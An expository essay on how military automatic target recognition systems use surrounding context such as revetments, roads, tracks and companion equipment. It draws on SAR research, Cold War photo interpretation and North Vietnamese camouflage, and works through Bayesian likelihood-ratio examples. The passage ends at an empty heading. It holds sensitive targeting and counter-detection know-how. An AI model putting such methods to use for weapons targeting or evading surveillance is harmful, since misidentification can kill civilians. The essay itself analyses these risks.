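# Context as evidence and as shortcut in automatic target recognition

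## What a target recognizer decides, and what counts as context

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find and classify military objects, mostly vehicles, aircraft, ships and weapons, in images from cameras, radar or other sensors. Armed forces want it because their sensors collect far more imagery than analysts can look through. A recognizer can use only the object's outline and brightness, or it can also use what lies around the object, such as the road it stands on, the earth bank beside it or other vehicles nearby. Context is everything in the image or accompanying data except the object itself. When an object covers too few pixels to be identified on its own, context can settle what it is. Context can also mislead, because surroundings differ from place to place and an opponent can alter them on purpose.

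Much of the research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image of the ground by combining echoes gathered along a flight path. Radar provides its own illumination and passes through cloud, so it works day and night in nearly all weather. But SAR images look little like photographs, because brightness records how strongly each patch of ground sends the radar pulse back toward the sensor. Smooth water looks dark because it reflects the pulse away, while metal corners look bright because they return it. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) name this gap between radar echoes and ordinary appearance as a main reason for automating recognition, since it makes the images hard for people to read.

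### From image to report

Recognition usually runs in stages. In principle, a program could search every spot in an image for every type of vehicle. Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) acknowledged in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* that the line between detection and recognition is ill defined, since recognition is arguably just the detection of one specific type. But algorithms built on that view needed prohibitive amounts of processing, so designers added a first stage that uses little computation to discard most of the data.

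*The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) gives figures for each stage of one such system. SAIP, a project of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, was meant to let two analysts and a supervisor produce in five minutes the kind of report that had taken seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty minutes. The test used 1,528 radar images of military vehicles and separate radar images of about 30 square kilometers of ground without targets, all at a resolution of 1 meter.

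The first stage finds candidates by comparing each pixel with the ground around it. The detector flags a pixel when (*x* − *m*)/*s* exceeds a threshold, which the team set at 3.5. Here *x* is the pixel's brightness, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness nearby. An army truck easily passes because the corner where two walls of its cargo bed meet the floor sends back a strong echo. The software then groups neighboring flagged pixels into objects about the size of a vehicle and cuts out a small image, called a chip, around each one. Many things other than vehicles also pass. Engineers use the word clutter for the radar return from the ground and vegetation around a target, and cultural clutter for buildings and other man-made things. A false alarm is a candidate that turns out to be clutter or some other object that isn't a target.

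Discrimination, the second stage, tries to reject the false alarms. SAIP did this with two scores. One used four measurements of the object, including its diameter and how much of it was bright, and the other used brightness statistics in rings around the chip's center. The third stage, classification, sharpened the chip and compared it with 72 stored templates for each vehicle type. Each template showed the vehicle from a slightly different direction. The classifier chose the type whose template differed least from the chip, or labeled the chip "unknown" if no template matched well. Finally, an analyst looked at the chip, the best-matching templates and a confidence value, established the true type, and could order a more detailed radar image at 0.3-meter resolution.

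| After this stage | Vehicles still in the running | False alarms in 30 km² | False alarms per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | 95% | 905 | 30 |
| Rejecting false alarms | 90% | 30 | 1 |
| Classifying | 80% | 3 | 0.1 |

The percentages are the system's recall, the share of real targets that it reports, which radar engineers often call the probability of detection. Each stage reduced false alarms but also lost some recall, and a designer can adjust this tradeoff in either direction by changing a threshold. The table isn't enough to calculate precision, the share of reports that are real targets, because precision also depends on how many targets are in the searched area.

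At the scale the SAIP team had in mind, the three false alarms would become 14,000 a day. Their drone radar was expected to cover 140,000 square kilometers daily at the same resolution, with 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer. If the area held 100 vehicles of interest, the system would report about 80 of them among the 14,000 false alarms. SAIP's full design therefore included several modules that considered more than the object's appearance, including the terrain, changes since earlier images, known man-made clutter, and whether the candidates were grouped like a military unit. Novak and colleagues left these modules out of the test, so their figures don't measure how much the modules helped.

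Later systems have kept the outline of this design but separate the stages less clearly. Zhou and colleagues note that "detection" once often meant only the first stage but now covers the second as well, and that "classification" refers to whatever follows. I use the terms this way from here on.

### Four questions in the word "target"

The word "target" has no fixed meaning, even among engineers. According to the survey *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018), "target" and "clutter" are terms of military origin whose definition depends on the application. A parked truck is a nuisance to someone counting tanks and the whole point to someone following supplies. The word also runs together four questions that call for different evidence:

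- Is something there, or is this bright patch only ground?
- What kind of object is it: a tank, a truck, a missile launcher?
- Which exact type is it, say a Soviet T-72 tank and not an American M1?
- May it be attacked?

An image can be good enough to answer one of these questions but not another. At 1 meter resolution, SAIP's detector picked out 95% of the vehicles. At that same resolution, without the sharpening step, the classifier was right only 45.4% of the time, compared with 93.9% at 0.3 meters. A report that the system "finds targets" at 1 meter would therefore be true for the first question but badly wrong for the third. The fourth question, whether the object is a military objective, is a legal one separate from the object's type, so a classification score can't answer it.

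How much the surroundings help also depends on what is being decided. Suppose a long truck stands beside a missile launcher at a base for the SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile carried on a wheeled vehicle. The launcher and the base make it almost certain that the truck belongs to a missile unit and is not an ordinary civilian truck. But they hardly help in deciding whether it is a second launcher or one of the vans that support the launchers, because both are equally expected at such a base, so someone has to look at the vehicle itself.

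Analysts have long worked this way. The US rating scale for imagery grades a picture from 0 to 9 by what a trained analyst could make out in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* lists this case at level 5, roughly 1 meter resolution, where the analyst should be able to tell an SS-25 launcher from a support van "in a known support base, when not covered by camouflage." The base narrows the possibilities to a short list, and the analyst must then use the vehicle's shape to choose among them. For other targets, nearby equipment can help identify the exact type. One task at level 8 is to identify the transloader for the SA-6, a truck that carries spare missiles for an air defense battery, "when other SA-6 equipment is present."

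None of this establishes whether a commander may attack the truck beside the launcher. The truck might be a fuel truck working for the unit or an ambulance that has stopped there.

### Why the object alone is often not enough

A Humvee is less than five meters long, so in a radar image with 1 meter resolution it fills a patch about five cells by two. Those ten cells preserve very little of the detail that distinguishes it from other vehicles. Novak and colleagues tested their classifier on 244 images of a Humvee, which it should have labeled unknown because it had no Humvee templates. It mistook the Humvee for an M113, a tracked armored carrier, 37 times at 0.3 meter resolution and 145 times at 1 meter.

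People have the same difficulty. Natural Resources Canada's *Elements of Visual Interpretation*, a primer on reading aerial and satellite images, points out that a view from directly above, at an odd scale and with the detail gone, can make even the most familiar object unrecognizable. The cues it lists for interpreters are tone, shape, size, pattern, texture, shadow and "association," which means the other recognizable features near the object. A dam is easy to identify partly because it lies across a river.

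Military teaching puts more weight on surroundings than the civilian primer does. The U.S. Army's *Analyze Military Activities and Installations on Aerial Imagery*, a training course for analysts, has them turn to surroundings when an object is one of many with a similar shape, when it is too small to identify by size, shape or shadow, or when everything else has failed. Yet it calls surroundings "probably the most important" of its five factors for military identification. In its example of two similar groups of buildings, the one among cultivated fields is a farm with a house, barn and silo, while the one beside a railroad track is a station with storage buildings and a water tank. The course also says the analyst must know the enemy's equipment, organization and tactics, as well as the local ground, just as recognizing the station from its track requires knowing how stations are laid out.

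Researchers in computer vision define context in several ways. In *Context in object detection*, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) sort it into three levels. Prior knowledge is what one knows before looking at the image, such as the place and season. Local context is what lies in and immediately around the object, and global context is the wider scene. Their local context includes the object's own appearance, which the definition used here excludes because the difficulty is separating the object's contribution from that of its surroundings. They argue that for very small objects, the adjacent pixels may help little and the wider scene more. Knowing where an object is likely to be also shortens the search, because the software can skip other areas. They also warn that objects in unusual places are harder to detect, and that using the wider scene alone can cause errors, because the same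 object can appear in different scenes, such as a dog in a park or a bedroom.

### The cues

A cue is a single contextual feature, such as a road or an earth bank, that is relevant to what the object is. Six kinds of cue are common in military imagery.

Roads matter both for where they lead and for the pattern they make. According to the Federation of American Scientists list, analysts can identify a site for the SA-5, a large Soviet air defense missile, from its road pattern and layout in images too coarse to show a vehicle. Water mainly helps rule targets out, since a bright object far out on a lake may be a boat but is not a tank. Revetments are banks of earth or concrete built to protect a weapon, vehicle or aircraft. When crews dig a gun in, they usually pile the soil around the edge, forming a ring that is visible from the air. A second U.S. Army course warns students not to confuse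 dug-in artillery positions with large bomb craters, which they can best tell apart by depth.

Tracks appear because a tank or truck flattens grass and earth, and the flattened surface reflects light differently. According to the U.S. Army course, one man's path across a grassy field can stay visible for up to 48 hours in images taken from 30,000 feet, depending on the weather. Tracks can also reveal a vehicle that the image does not show. A tank parked in the shadow of a building is easy to overlook, but the Army tells its analysts that tracks leading up to the building and not away from it are a reason to look again.

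Companion equipment is equipment found near the target, such as the launcher next to a truck or the radar that normally accompanies anti-aircraft guns. Ground texture, the sixth cue, is how evenly or roughly the brightness varies over a patch of land. A forest canopy looks mottled, for example, and a field looks smooth. Natural Resources Canada ranks texture among the most important elements for telling features apart in radar images. It is also the cue that people use least deliberately of the six. An analyst who relies on a revetment generally knows it and can say so, but would not think to mention the grain of the soil around a vehicle, which a trained network can still pick up.

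### When a cue is a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not under the conditions where the recognizer will be used. In an often-repeated story, an army's neural network seemed to find tanks in photographs but had learned only to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the story going back to 1992, found that they contradict one another, and concluded that the event probably never happened.

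Most research on radar target recognition relies on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of vehicles. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) report in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* that its backgrounds allow high recognition rates even when the target is absent.

A cue is a shortcut if its link to a class holds in the training data but not where the recognizer will be used. Only some contextual cues are shortcuts, and a shortcut can also come from something other than context, such as a sensor fault that happened to affect every picture of one vehicle type. If every launcher in a training set sat in a revetment at its home base and every truck stood on an open road, software could learn to equate revetments with launchers. It would do very well on more pictures of the same bases, but it would miss launchers in the woods and identify a truck in a revetment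 as a launcher.

The revetment is the same bank of earth in both cases, and it was good evidence for an analyst at the home base. But the analyst can stop using it after hearing that the launchers have moved. A network trained on whole chips receives one block of pixel values that doesn't mark where the vehicle ends and the ground begins, and training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label.

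## Why a surrounding feature goes with a target

How much to trust a revetment as evidence of a launcher depends on why the two appear together. Some features accompany a target because it can't exist or work without them. Others are there because crews habitually put them there, or only because of where someone chose to take the pictures. These associations fail in different ways, and an opponent can deliberately break some of them.

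### Five causes

The strongest links between a target and its surroundings come from physical limits. A ship needs enough water to float in, but a navy can hide that water from view. Puchalla's *Communist Defense Against Aerial Surveillance in Southeast Asia* describes how North Vietnamese crews dredged small slips into river banks and moored vessels there under the trees. Interpreters also found caves on offshore islands, some 70 feet wide and 50 feet high, that could have hidden the navy's largest warship. Software that looked for bright objects on open water would have missed ships in either place, even though they were afloat.

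A target's function also ties it to its surroundings. A missile launcher towed by a truck needs a road and a level place to stand, and a radar needs a clear view of the horizon. An opponent can break these links, but usually the equipment then works less well or is harder to supply. The North Vietnamese put radars in woods and villages, where they worked less well, and Puchalla thought that this and similar choices for radio sites were perhaps their biggest operational sacrifices for camouflage. On Nui Vien mountain, interpreters had trouble finding a radar site because no tracks led to it. Helicopters had carried everything up, including the radar and a crane truck. That is feasible for one radar, but few armies could supply all their truck parks by helicopter.

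The target itself produces some cues. A tank leaves tracks, a moving ship leaves a wake, and anything tall casts a shadow. A shadow can also reveal a shape that a view from above hides. One North Vietnamese radar van stood in the shade of tall village trees, and interpreters found it by its antenna's shadow on the ground. Elsewhere, crews painted rails and crossties on the roofs of railroad cars to imitate empty track, but the cars still cast shadows. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Shapes and Patterns*, the best photographs came from early morning or late afternoon flights because of such shadows.

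A target's effects on its surroundings appear only under the right conditions. A tank leaves no tracks on concrete, an anchored ship has no wake, and a photograph taken under thick cloud has hardly any shadows. A radar shadow is the strip behind an object that the pulse can't reach, so it depends on the radar's direction, not the sun. Tracks can also be present without a target, because they remain after a vehicle leaves and people can forge them. At a decoy anti-aircraft site near Hanoi, someone had driven a vehicle around the dummy guns to make the place look used.

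Standard site layouts and the practice of parking under trees come from habit and doctrine, not physical necessity. A commander can order a change, and has good reason to once an enemy uses these patterns to choose targets. North Vietnam kept its fuel in several large depots until American aircraft began bombing them in June 1966. By November 1968, Puchalla reports, it had more than 500 small storage areas, and in one case crews had buried the tanks in a cemetery.

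Finally, the way people collect the data can create a correlation that exists only in that data. If a test crew parks each vehicle on its own patch of grass and takes all its pictures there, the grass predicts the vehicle perfectly in those pictures but not in pictures from another field. Something like this happened with the MSTAR radar images, whose backgrounds can reveal the target. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces many such correlations to biased selection of the training examples.

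They also explain why ordinary training doesn't correct the problem. Training minimizes the average error over all examples, so a rare group counts for little. Suppose a training set has 95 launchers in revetments and 5 in the open. A rule based only on the bank of earth finds 95% of the launchers but none of those in the open. Ye and colleagues add that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, such as a background, rather than complicated ones, such as an object's shape, even when both predict the label equally well.

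A cue often has more than one cause. The table gives the main ones for each of the six cues common in military imagery.

| Cue | Why it goes with a target | What breaks the link | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Function: heavy equipment needs a way in | Helicopters bring the equipment, or trees hide the road | A farm, quarry or village needs the road |
| Revetments | Habit, prompted by the need for protection | Crews expect to move soon and don't dig, or they leave and the bank stays | An abandoned site, or a bank around a civilian fuel tank |
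| Water | Physical limit: ships must float | Crews hide the ship in a cave or under trees, or put it in dry dock | Fishing boats and barges use the same water |
| Tracks | Effect of the vehicle's weight | Hard ground, rain, or crews who cover the tracks | A tractor, or a vehicle that left days ago |
| Companion equipment | Function, or one order that sends both items | Crews spread the equipment out or substitute other models | Trucks, cranes and generators have many civilian uses |
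| Ground texture | Often data collection; sometimes an effect, such as churned soil | A new place, season or sensor | Soil type, crops or recent weather |

The last column matters even when the link between feature and target is strong. Every warship at sea is surrounded by water, but so is every fishing boat, so water doesn't help tell them apart. A cue's value therefore depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears when the target is present than when it is absent.

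### Missile sites in Cuba

Photo interpreters had to sort cues in this way long before anyone trained a network to recognize targets. In 1962 one of their most useful cues was the layout of sites for the SA-2, a Soviet missile for shooting down high-flying aircraft. Six launchers stood in a ring around a radar, and from above the site looked like a six-pointed star. The National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* shows a completed site with this pattern and a site under construction at La Coloma, Cuba, on August 29, 1962. The CIA counted eight sites in preparation in that day's photographs, according to a September 3 report that Alpha History reprints.

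The star layout follows partly from how the weapon works. O'Connor (2009) explains in *Soviet/Russian SAM Site Configuration* that a single radar, connected by cables to all six launchers, guided their missiles. With the radar in the middle and the launchers facing outward, the battery covered every direction. But O'Connor also shows that the weapon worked in other arrangements: Egyptian sites with the launchers close to the radar, a half circle near Shanghai, where China used its own copy of the missile, and a Libyan site without proper revetments. Only the radar and the launchers appear in every layout. This suggests that the weapon needed those parts to function, but that arranging them in a star was largely habit.

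The surroundings mattered even more in that autumn's best-known discovery, the Soviet ballistic missiles that could reach the United States. Vincent DiRenzo, who led the team that found them, was certain of the identification. But according to White (2012) in *Photo Interpreters Recall Cuban Missile Crisis*, the pictures showed only long objects under canvas, which a layman could have taken for almost anything.

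Analysts identified those objects by what lay around them. The Defense Department captions that Anson published in *Photo Interpretation and the Cuban Crisis* list the contents of the San Cristobal site on October 14: four erectors for raising missiles, seven missile trailers near two large tents, and tank trailers for oxidizer, which rocket fuel needs to burn. Low-level photographs on October 23 also showed cables between an erector and a control van, and Atomic Archive's *MRBM Field Launch Site* notes extensive vehicle tracks that day. White reports that at one missile site, analysts concluded from tracks leading to a tent that a weapon in a high state of readiness was there. A tent or a tank trailer alone would have been weak evidence, but few other activities need all of these things in one clearing. The interpreters also compared the objects with measured photographs of known Soviet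 missiles.

After the Cuban missile crisis, interpreters watched for missiles that might be hidden in Cuba's caves, which seldom have roads to their mouths. According to Time's *Cameras Aloft*, an interpreter who saw a heavy vehicle's track running into a mountainside would check earlier pictures of the same place to find out how old the track was, because only a fresh one was a reason to suspect a missile inside.

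Interpreters also had to decide which equipment was distinctive. In *Comparison of Cruise-Missile Launch Sites in Cuba, China, and the USSR* (1963), analysts at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), the CIA's office for reading reconnaissance photographs, set aside the tracked tractors and ordinary cargo trucks because other vehicles could easily replace them. They gave more weight to connections between pieces of equipment. At Santa Cruz del Norte, they couldn't identify one piece of equipment but labeled it a possible generator because cables ran from it to the launchers and it occupied the same position as a generator at a site near Banes.

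Comparing sites also showed that some features of the layout were incidental. The two launchers' lines of fire converged at Banes, ran parallel at Santa Cruz and diverged at Siguanea. Anyone who had seen only Banes might have taken the convergence for part of the pattern. A second site near Banes had two launch revetments and eight other revetments, but NPIC had seen no missile equipment there.

### How North Vietnam weakened the cue

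On April 5, 1965, an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the star-shaped layout in North Vietnam. US Air Force intelligence officers knew the shape and concluded that the country was building its first SA-2 site, according to Vietnam Air Losses' *The SA-2 SAM (Jul 1965)*. They could identify the site before it had any missiles.

A finished site, however, didn't have to contain missiles. NPIC's *Status of North Vietnam SAM Sites* (1966) lists 64 sites known by that January, of which 49 were complete. Interpreters had never seen 29 of the 49 occupied. They had seen 16 occupied, two of them by dummy equipment, and were unsure about the remaining four of the 49. Aircraft didn't photograph the sites continuously, so missiles may have come and gone between flights. Even so, a star was much better evidence that somebody had prepared a place for SA-2s than that any were there.

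After the first successes of the Wild Weasels, American aircraft that hunted missile sites, the North Vietnamese began to lay out sites irregularly to make them harder to spot, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *SA-2 site*. Six site descriptions from August 1966 in NPIC's *Ha Noi SAM Site B17A-2* (1966) include both old and new layouts. One site was a star with six revetted launch positions, all empty. Three were irregular and also had empty launch positions. The two occupied sites had no road network, and the analysts couldn't determine the layout of either. At one of them, near Thanh Hoa, three camouflaged missiles stood on launchers without revetments. Six sites are too few to establish a rate, but software that scored these by star shape, revetments and roads would have ranked an empty site first.

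By November 1968 interpreters had identified about 369 sites, and Puchalla reports that more than half had no revetments. Crews set up on plantations, in villages and in bombed-out barracks, disturbed the ground as little as possible, and soon moved on. Even the number of launchers varied. NPIC's *SAM Installation Series Vinh SAM Site A01-2* (1967) describes an irregular site with four launchers, all carrying missiles, and NPIC (1972) describes another site with four unrevetted positions. O'Connor found four launchers, not six, at every Vietnamese site he examined decades later. He wasn't sure why, but suggested the army might be saving on upkeep.

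Missile crews were in danger without revetments. General S. F. Vikhor, a deputy commander of the Soviet air defense missile troops, described the problem in a secret 1967 article, translated in the CIA's *Military Thought (USSR)* (1973). In March 1966, fragments from an American rocket set fire to a missile on its launcher, and the warhead exploded and damaged four more missiles. At sites without earthworks, crews lost more to fragments of their own missiles than directly to American weapons. Vikhor wrote that the North Vietnamese had therefore begun to dig full emplacements for their launchers.

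That seems to conflict with Puchalla's count, probably because the two describe different sites. Vikhor says that some batteries stayed near Hanoi and Haiphong to defend the cities, while others fired from ambush elsewhere. A crew that expected to stay had good reason to build an earth bank, but if the crew was about to leave, the fresh earth mostly helped the enemy find it. So whether a launcher had a revetment depended on how long it would be there, which a single image doesn't show.

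The North Vietnamese also created cues where there were no missiles. They built dummy sites and imitated launches with explosive charges and smoke pots, most successfully when a real battery was firing three to five kilometers away. Vikhor estimated that a quarter of American strikes fell on dummy sites or on sites the crews had already left. Real launches raised dust, and pilots sometimes bombed it after the wind had carried it away from the launchers. Crews learned to wet the ground before firing, and they left the grass growing on the roads inside their sites.

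Puchalla concluded nearly the opposite, that North Vietnamese deception had generally failed because the interpreters were so thorough. In his examples, crews who planted bushes to hide a road often spaced them too evenly, which made a pattern of its own. In Laos, a trellis built to cover a new road formed a grid that marked the exact route. Fake cable bridges lacked anchorages and usable approach roads, and this missing context exposed them as decoys. Interpreters knew the size of the aircraft revetments at Hoa Lac airfield and used them for scale, so they could tell that the dummy jets parked inside had the wrong proportions.

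But Puchalla could describe only the deceptions that interpreters had seen through, so his examples are weak evidence of how many succeeded. Vikhor was counting attacks by pilots, who had seconds to decide, while an interpreter had hours and several photographs. Puchalla observes that a crude replica may be enough to divert a fast-flying pilot. A recognizer that must report from a single image is closer to the pilot's position.

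A missile battery's radar signal was a much harder cue to give up. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *SA-2 surface to air missile* shows a site in January 1967 that is difficult to spot even though its six launchers stand in revetments. Wild Weasel crews found such sites with electronic equipment instead. A battery needed its radar to guide a missile. When the Americans fired missiles that homed on the radar signal, the battery's crew could turn the antenna away and stop transmitting, but Vikhor conceded that this also stopped the battery from fighting.

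### Four meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other and the match comes from chance or from some third factor. By that definition a cue is spurious or it isn't, whatever anyone wants to use it for. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, collected 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and coded why each one treated such correlations as a problem. Only 12 of the papers, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. Bell and Wang identified four other grounds, and a single paper could use several:

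- Generalizability (44%): the correlation doesn't hold in new data.
- Relevance (36%): the feature has nothing to do with the task.
- Harmfulness (28%): using the correlation does social or ethical harm.
- Human-likeness (18%): a person doing the same task wouldn't use the feature.

These reasons can conflict. For example, a recognizer might use a revetment, built by a crew for an SA-2 launcher outside Hanoi in 1965, to label whatever stands inside it.

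Whether the bank is relevant depends on the researcher's idea of the task and can't be determined from the pixels. If the task is to tell a launcher from a fuel truck, the bank is background, which Ye and colleagues count among the "non-essential" features of an image. If the task is to find missile sites, the bank is part of what the software should look for. Bell and Wang make the same point about photographs in general.

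The revetment generalizes well to other permanent sites from 1965, but badly to sites from 1968, when most known sites had no revetments. Bell and Wang complain that when researchers demand generalizability, they rarely specify which new data they have in mind. Unless they do, the demand is impossible to meet, because one can always imagine conditions in which a given correlation fails.

The revetment passes the human-likeness test in both years, since interpreters used revetments throughout the war. Ground texture could fail the test, because interpreters seldom use it deliberately, yet a network's predictions from it might still be accurate in new places. There is little reason to reject a cue only because people overlook it, although they will find it harder to tell when it has become unreliable.

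The harm from a wrong label depends on what happens after the software applies it. If an analyst checks it, the mistake wastes a few minutes. But an automatic strike on anything inside an old revetment could kill people who have nothing to do with missiles, because revetments outlast the weapons in them. O'Connor can still pick out SA-2 sites that have been unused for a long time, and he shows a launch site for an older Soviet missile that has become a residential area.

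A recognizer's cues must first generalize, because a cue that no longer predicts the target is useless, however natural it seems to an analyst. But generalizing is not enough, because a cue that is right nearly everywhere can still cause serious harm if it fails in places where civilians live.

### Does a cue have to be a cause?

A stricter rule that accepted only causal features would be wrong for recognizing targets in images, because it would exclude even the target's own outline. The usual test of causation is to change one thing and see whether the other changes. A revetment fails this test because a launcher that leaves it is still a launcher, and a bus with earth piled around it is still a bus. Tracks fail because raking them over doesn't alter the tank. The tank's outline in the image also fails, because painting over those pixels doesn't alter the tank either.

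Relaxing the rule to admit effects of the target as well as causes would let in the outline, the shadow and the tracks, but it would still exclude companion equipment. A radar van and the launcher beside it don't cause each other. Both are there because a commander sent them. Bell and Wang give a similar example: the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a bright night helps predict the tide even though moonlight doesn't move the sea. They call this correlation technically spurious but useful, because the natural pattern behind it is stable. A commander's order is less dependable than the moon, but while it stands, ignoring the van means losing good evidence that the launcher is there.

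A cue can mislead even when it has a causal link to the target. Missile launches did raise the dust that American pilots bombed, and a real vehicle made the tracks at the decoy site near Hanoi. Some useful cues also aren't causal, so it is wrong to claim that only causal features are legitimate.

The causal view still helps predict which correlations will break. In 1962 an analyst who understood the SA-2 could have worked out that the launchers would always need their radar but were arranged in a star only by custom. Software trained on photographs of star-shaped sites couldn't have, because the radar and the star appeared together every time. As Bell and Wang point out, training data are a snapshot of the world, and the learning program can't move a launcher to see what happens. Either someone who knows the equipment must supply that knowledge, or the training images must come from places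 that differ enough to separate the stable features from the rest.

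## How much weight a surrounding feature deserves

An analyst who knows why revetments accompany launchers still has to decide how much to trust a revetment as evidence. A bank of earth around a blurred object might make a launcher almost certain or only slightly more likely. The result depends on how common launchers are among the candidates, how much this object looks like one, and how much more often revetments appear with launchers than with other things. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these numbers.

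### Multiplying the odds

Let *L* mean that the candidate is a launcher and *N* that it is something else. Let *a* stand for the object's measured appearance and *r* for the presence of a revetment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a launcher:

*P*(*L* | *a*, *r*) = *P*(*a*, *r* | *L*) × *P*(*L*) / *P*(*a*, *r*)

The vertical bar means "given," so *P*(*a*, *r* | *L*) is the probability that a launcher would have this appearance and also stand in a revetment. The same formula with *N* in place of *L* gives the probability that the candidate is something else. Dividing one formula by the other cancels *P*(*a*, *r*) and leaves the odds:

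*P*(*L* | *a*, *r*) / *P*(*N* | *a*, *r*) = [*P*(*L*) / *P*(*N*)] × [*P*(*a*, *r* | *L*) / *P*(*a*, *r* | *N*)]

Odds of 2 mean two chances in favor for every one against, or a probability of two thirds. In general, odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

The last bracket covers appearance and revetment jointly. To estimate it directly, a designer would need pictures of launchers and other objects in every combination of appearance and surroundings. Designers usually avoid this by assuming that the two are independent given the class, so that *P*(*a*, *r* | *L*) = *P*(*a* | *L*) × *P*(*r* | *L*), and likewise for *N*. The bracket then splits into two likelihood ratios:

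odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for appearance × ratio for revetment

The assumption allows appearance and revetments to be correlated across all candidates, as they will be if both are correlated with launchers. It requires only that launchers look the same to the recognizer whether or not they are in revetments, and that the same is true of non-launchers.

Even that is seldom quite true. A bank can hide a launcher's wheels or cast a shadow across it, making it match the stored templates less well. The problem is bigger if the appearance score comes from a network trained on whole chips, because the network may already have used the bank as evidence. Multiplying by the revetment's ratio would then count that evidence twice.

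### One launcher in a thousand candidates

In an invented example, one candidate in 1,000 is a launcher, so the odds start at 1 to 999. Half of all launchers look as much like a launcher as the object being assessed, but only 1% of other candidates do. The object's appearance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50, which raises the odds to 50 to 999, a probability of 4.8%.

The figure is low because launchers are rare. A million candidates would include 1,000 launchers, 500 of which would pass the appearance test. But 1% of the other 999,000 would also pass, giving 9,990 false alarms.

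This is easy to miss in software. If engineers train a network on equal numbers of launchers and other objects, the training odds are 1 to 1, and a well-calibrated network would give the same object a score of 98%. That score is correct for the training set but about twenty times too high for the candidates the network processes in use. To correct it, engineers can convert the score to odds, divide by the training odds, and multiply by the real odds.

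Now suppose the object is in a revetment, as are 80% of launchers but only 2% of other candidates. The revetment's likelihood ratio is 40, and the odds become 2,000/999, a probability of 66.7%. Among the million candidates, 400 launchers and about 200 other objects have both the appearance and the revetment.

The base rate still matters after the recognizer has accounted for both the object's appearance and the revetment. If only one candidate in 10,000 were a launcher, the same evidence would give a 16.7% probability that this one is a launcher. Near a base where one candidate in 100 is a launcher, the probability would be 95.3%. A war can move the base rate in either direction within days, as when launchers leave their garrisons for the countryside, even if the recognizer's images of individual objects stay the same.

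| Evidence the system counts | Multiplication | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 1/999 × 50 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Appearance and revetment | 1/999 × 50 × 40 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| The same, where farm banks are common | 1/999 × 50 × 40 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Revetment without appearance | 1/999 × 40 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Appearance, revetment and a redundant cue | 1/999 × 50 × 40 × 40 | 98.8% | 66.7% |

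### The same bank in farm country

Suppose the army moves the system to a region where farmers build earth banks around fuel tanks and machinery. 80% of launchers are still in revetments, but so are 20% of other candidates. The true ratio has fallen from 40 to 4, and the true probability from 66.7% to 16.7%. The system will still report 66.7% unless someone updates the ratio it uses.

In a million candidates, the system still correctly reports 400 launchers, but its false reports rise from about 200 to about 2,000. A test that measured only recall would not detect this increase. A likelihood ratio therefore applies only to a particular place and time, and a system that moves to a new theater needs a new one.

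One of the two rates in that new ratio is easy to measure. Launchers are so rare that the share of all candidates with banks around them is almost exactly the share among objects that aren't launchers. A team could get it by counting banks in a sample of local images, without identifying any objects. Measuring the other rate, how often launchers there have banks around them, requires either confirmed launchers or good knowledge of the enemy's habits.

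The enemy can change how often launchers have revetments, as North Vietnam's missile crews did by leaving most of their sites without them. If only 40% of launchers in the invented example had revetments, and banks elsewhere were as rare as at first, the ratio would be 20 and the object in the revetment would have a 50% probability of being a launcher.

The change also affects launchers in the open, because a missing revetment is evidence too. When 80% of launchers have a revetment and 98% of other candidates lack one, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2. That lowers the probability that an object with the right appearance is a launcher from 4.8% to 1.0%. Once most crews have stopped digging, the correct probability is 3.0%. A system still using the old numbers would overrate objects in revetments and underrate launchers in the open.

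### A revetment with nothing recognizable in it

Without the appearance evidence, the revetment raises the probability to only 3.8%, even at the original site, where its ratio of 40 is correct, so about 25 of every 26 candidates in revetments there are something else. Context with a high ratio can therefore be far too weak to support a report by itself.

It can still help an analyst decide where to look. In the invented example, only about 2% of candidates are in revetments, but they include 80% of the launchers. An analyst who can order only a limited number of high-resolution images would do well to start there.

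Appearance alone or the revetment alone gives a probability below 5% that an object is a launcher, but together they give 66.7%. The combination is much stronger because the two cues produce false alarms on different objects. A truck that resembles a launcher is rarely in a revetment, and most things in revetments don't resemble launchers. The advantage would disappear if both cues produced false alarms on the same objects.

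### Counting one bank twice

Suppose an engineer adds a detector for the crescent-shaped shadow that a bank casts on the ground. The crescent alone also has a ratio of 40. Multiplying by this ratio raises the odds to 80,000/999, so the system reports a 98.8% probability of a launcher. But every bank in these images casts a crescent, so the second detector is only detecting the bank again. About 200 of the 600 or so objects that the system now reports with near certainty are still not launchers.

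The correct ratio for the crescent is the one that remains when the revetment is already known:

*P*(crescent | revetment, *L*) / *P*(crescent | revetment, *N*)

Here both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the answer stays at 66.7%. Most pairs of cues are only partly redundant. If the crescent had a remaining ratio of 6, the answer would be 92.3%. The ratio for each new cue has to be measured among objects that already have the earlier cues, so it can't be found by testing the cues one at a time.

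Double counting is also harder to notice than the effect of a move to farm country, because it doesn't add false objects to those that look right and sit in revetments. It only makes the system more confident about them. To detect it, someone has to compare the stated probabilities with how often the reports are right.

### Changing the prior near a hedge

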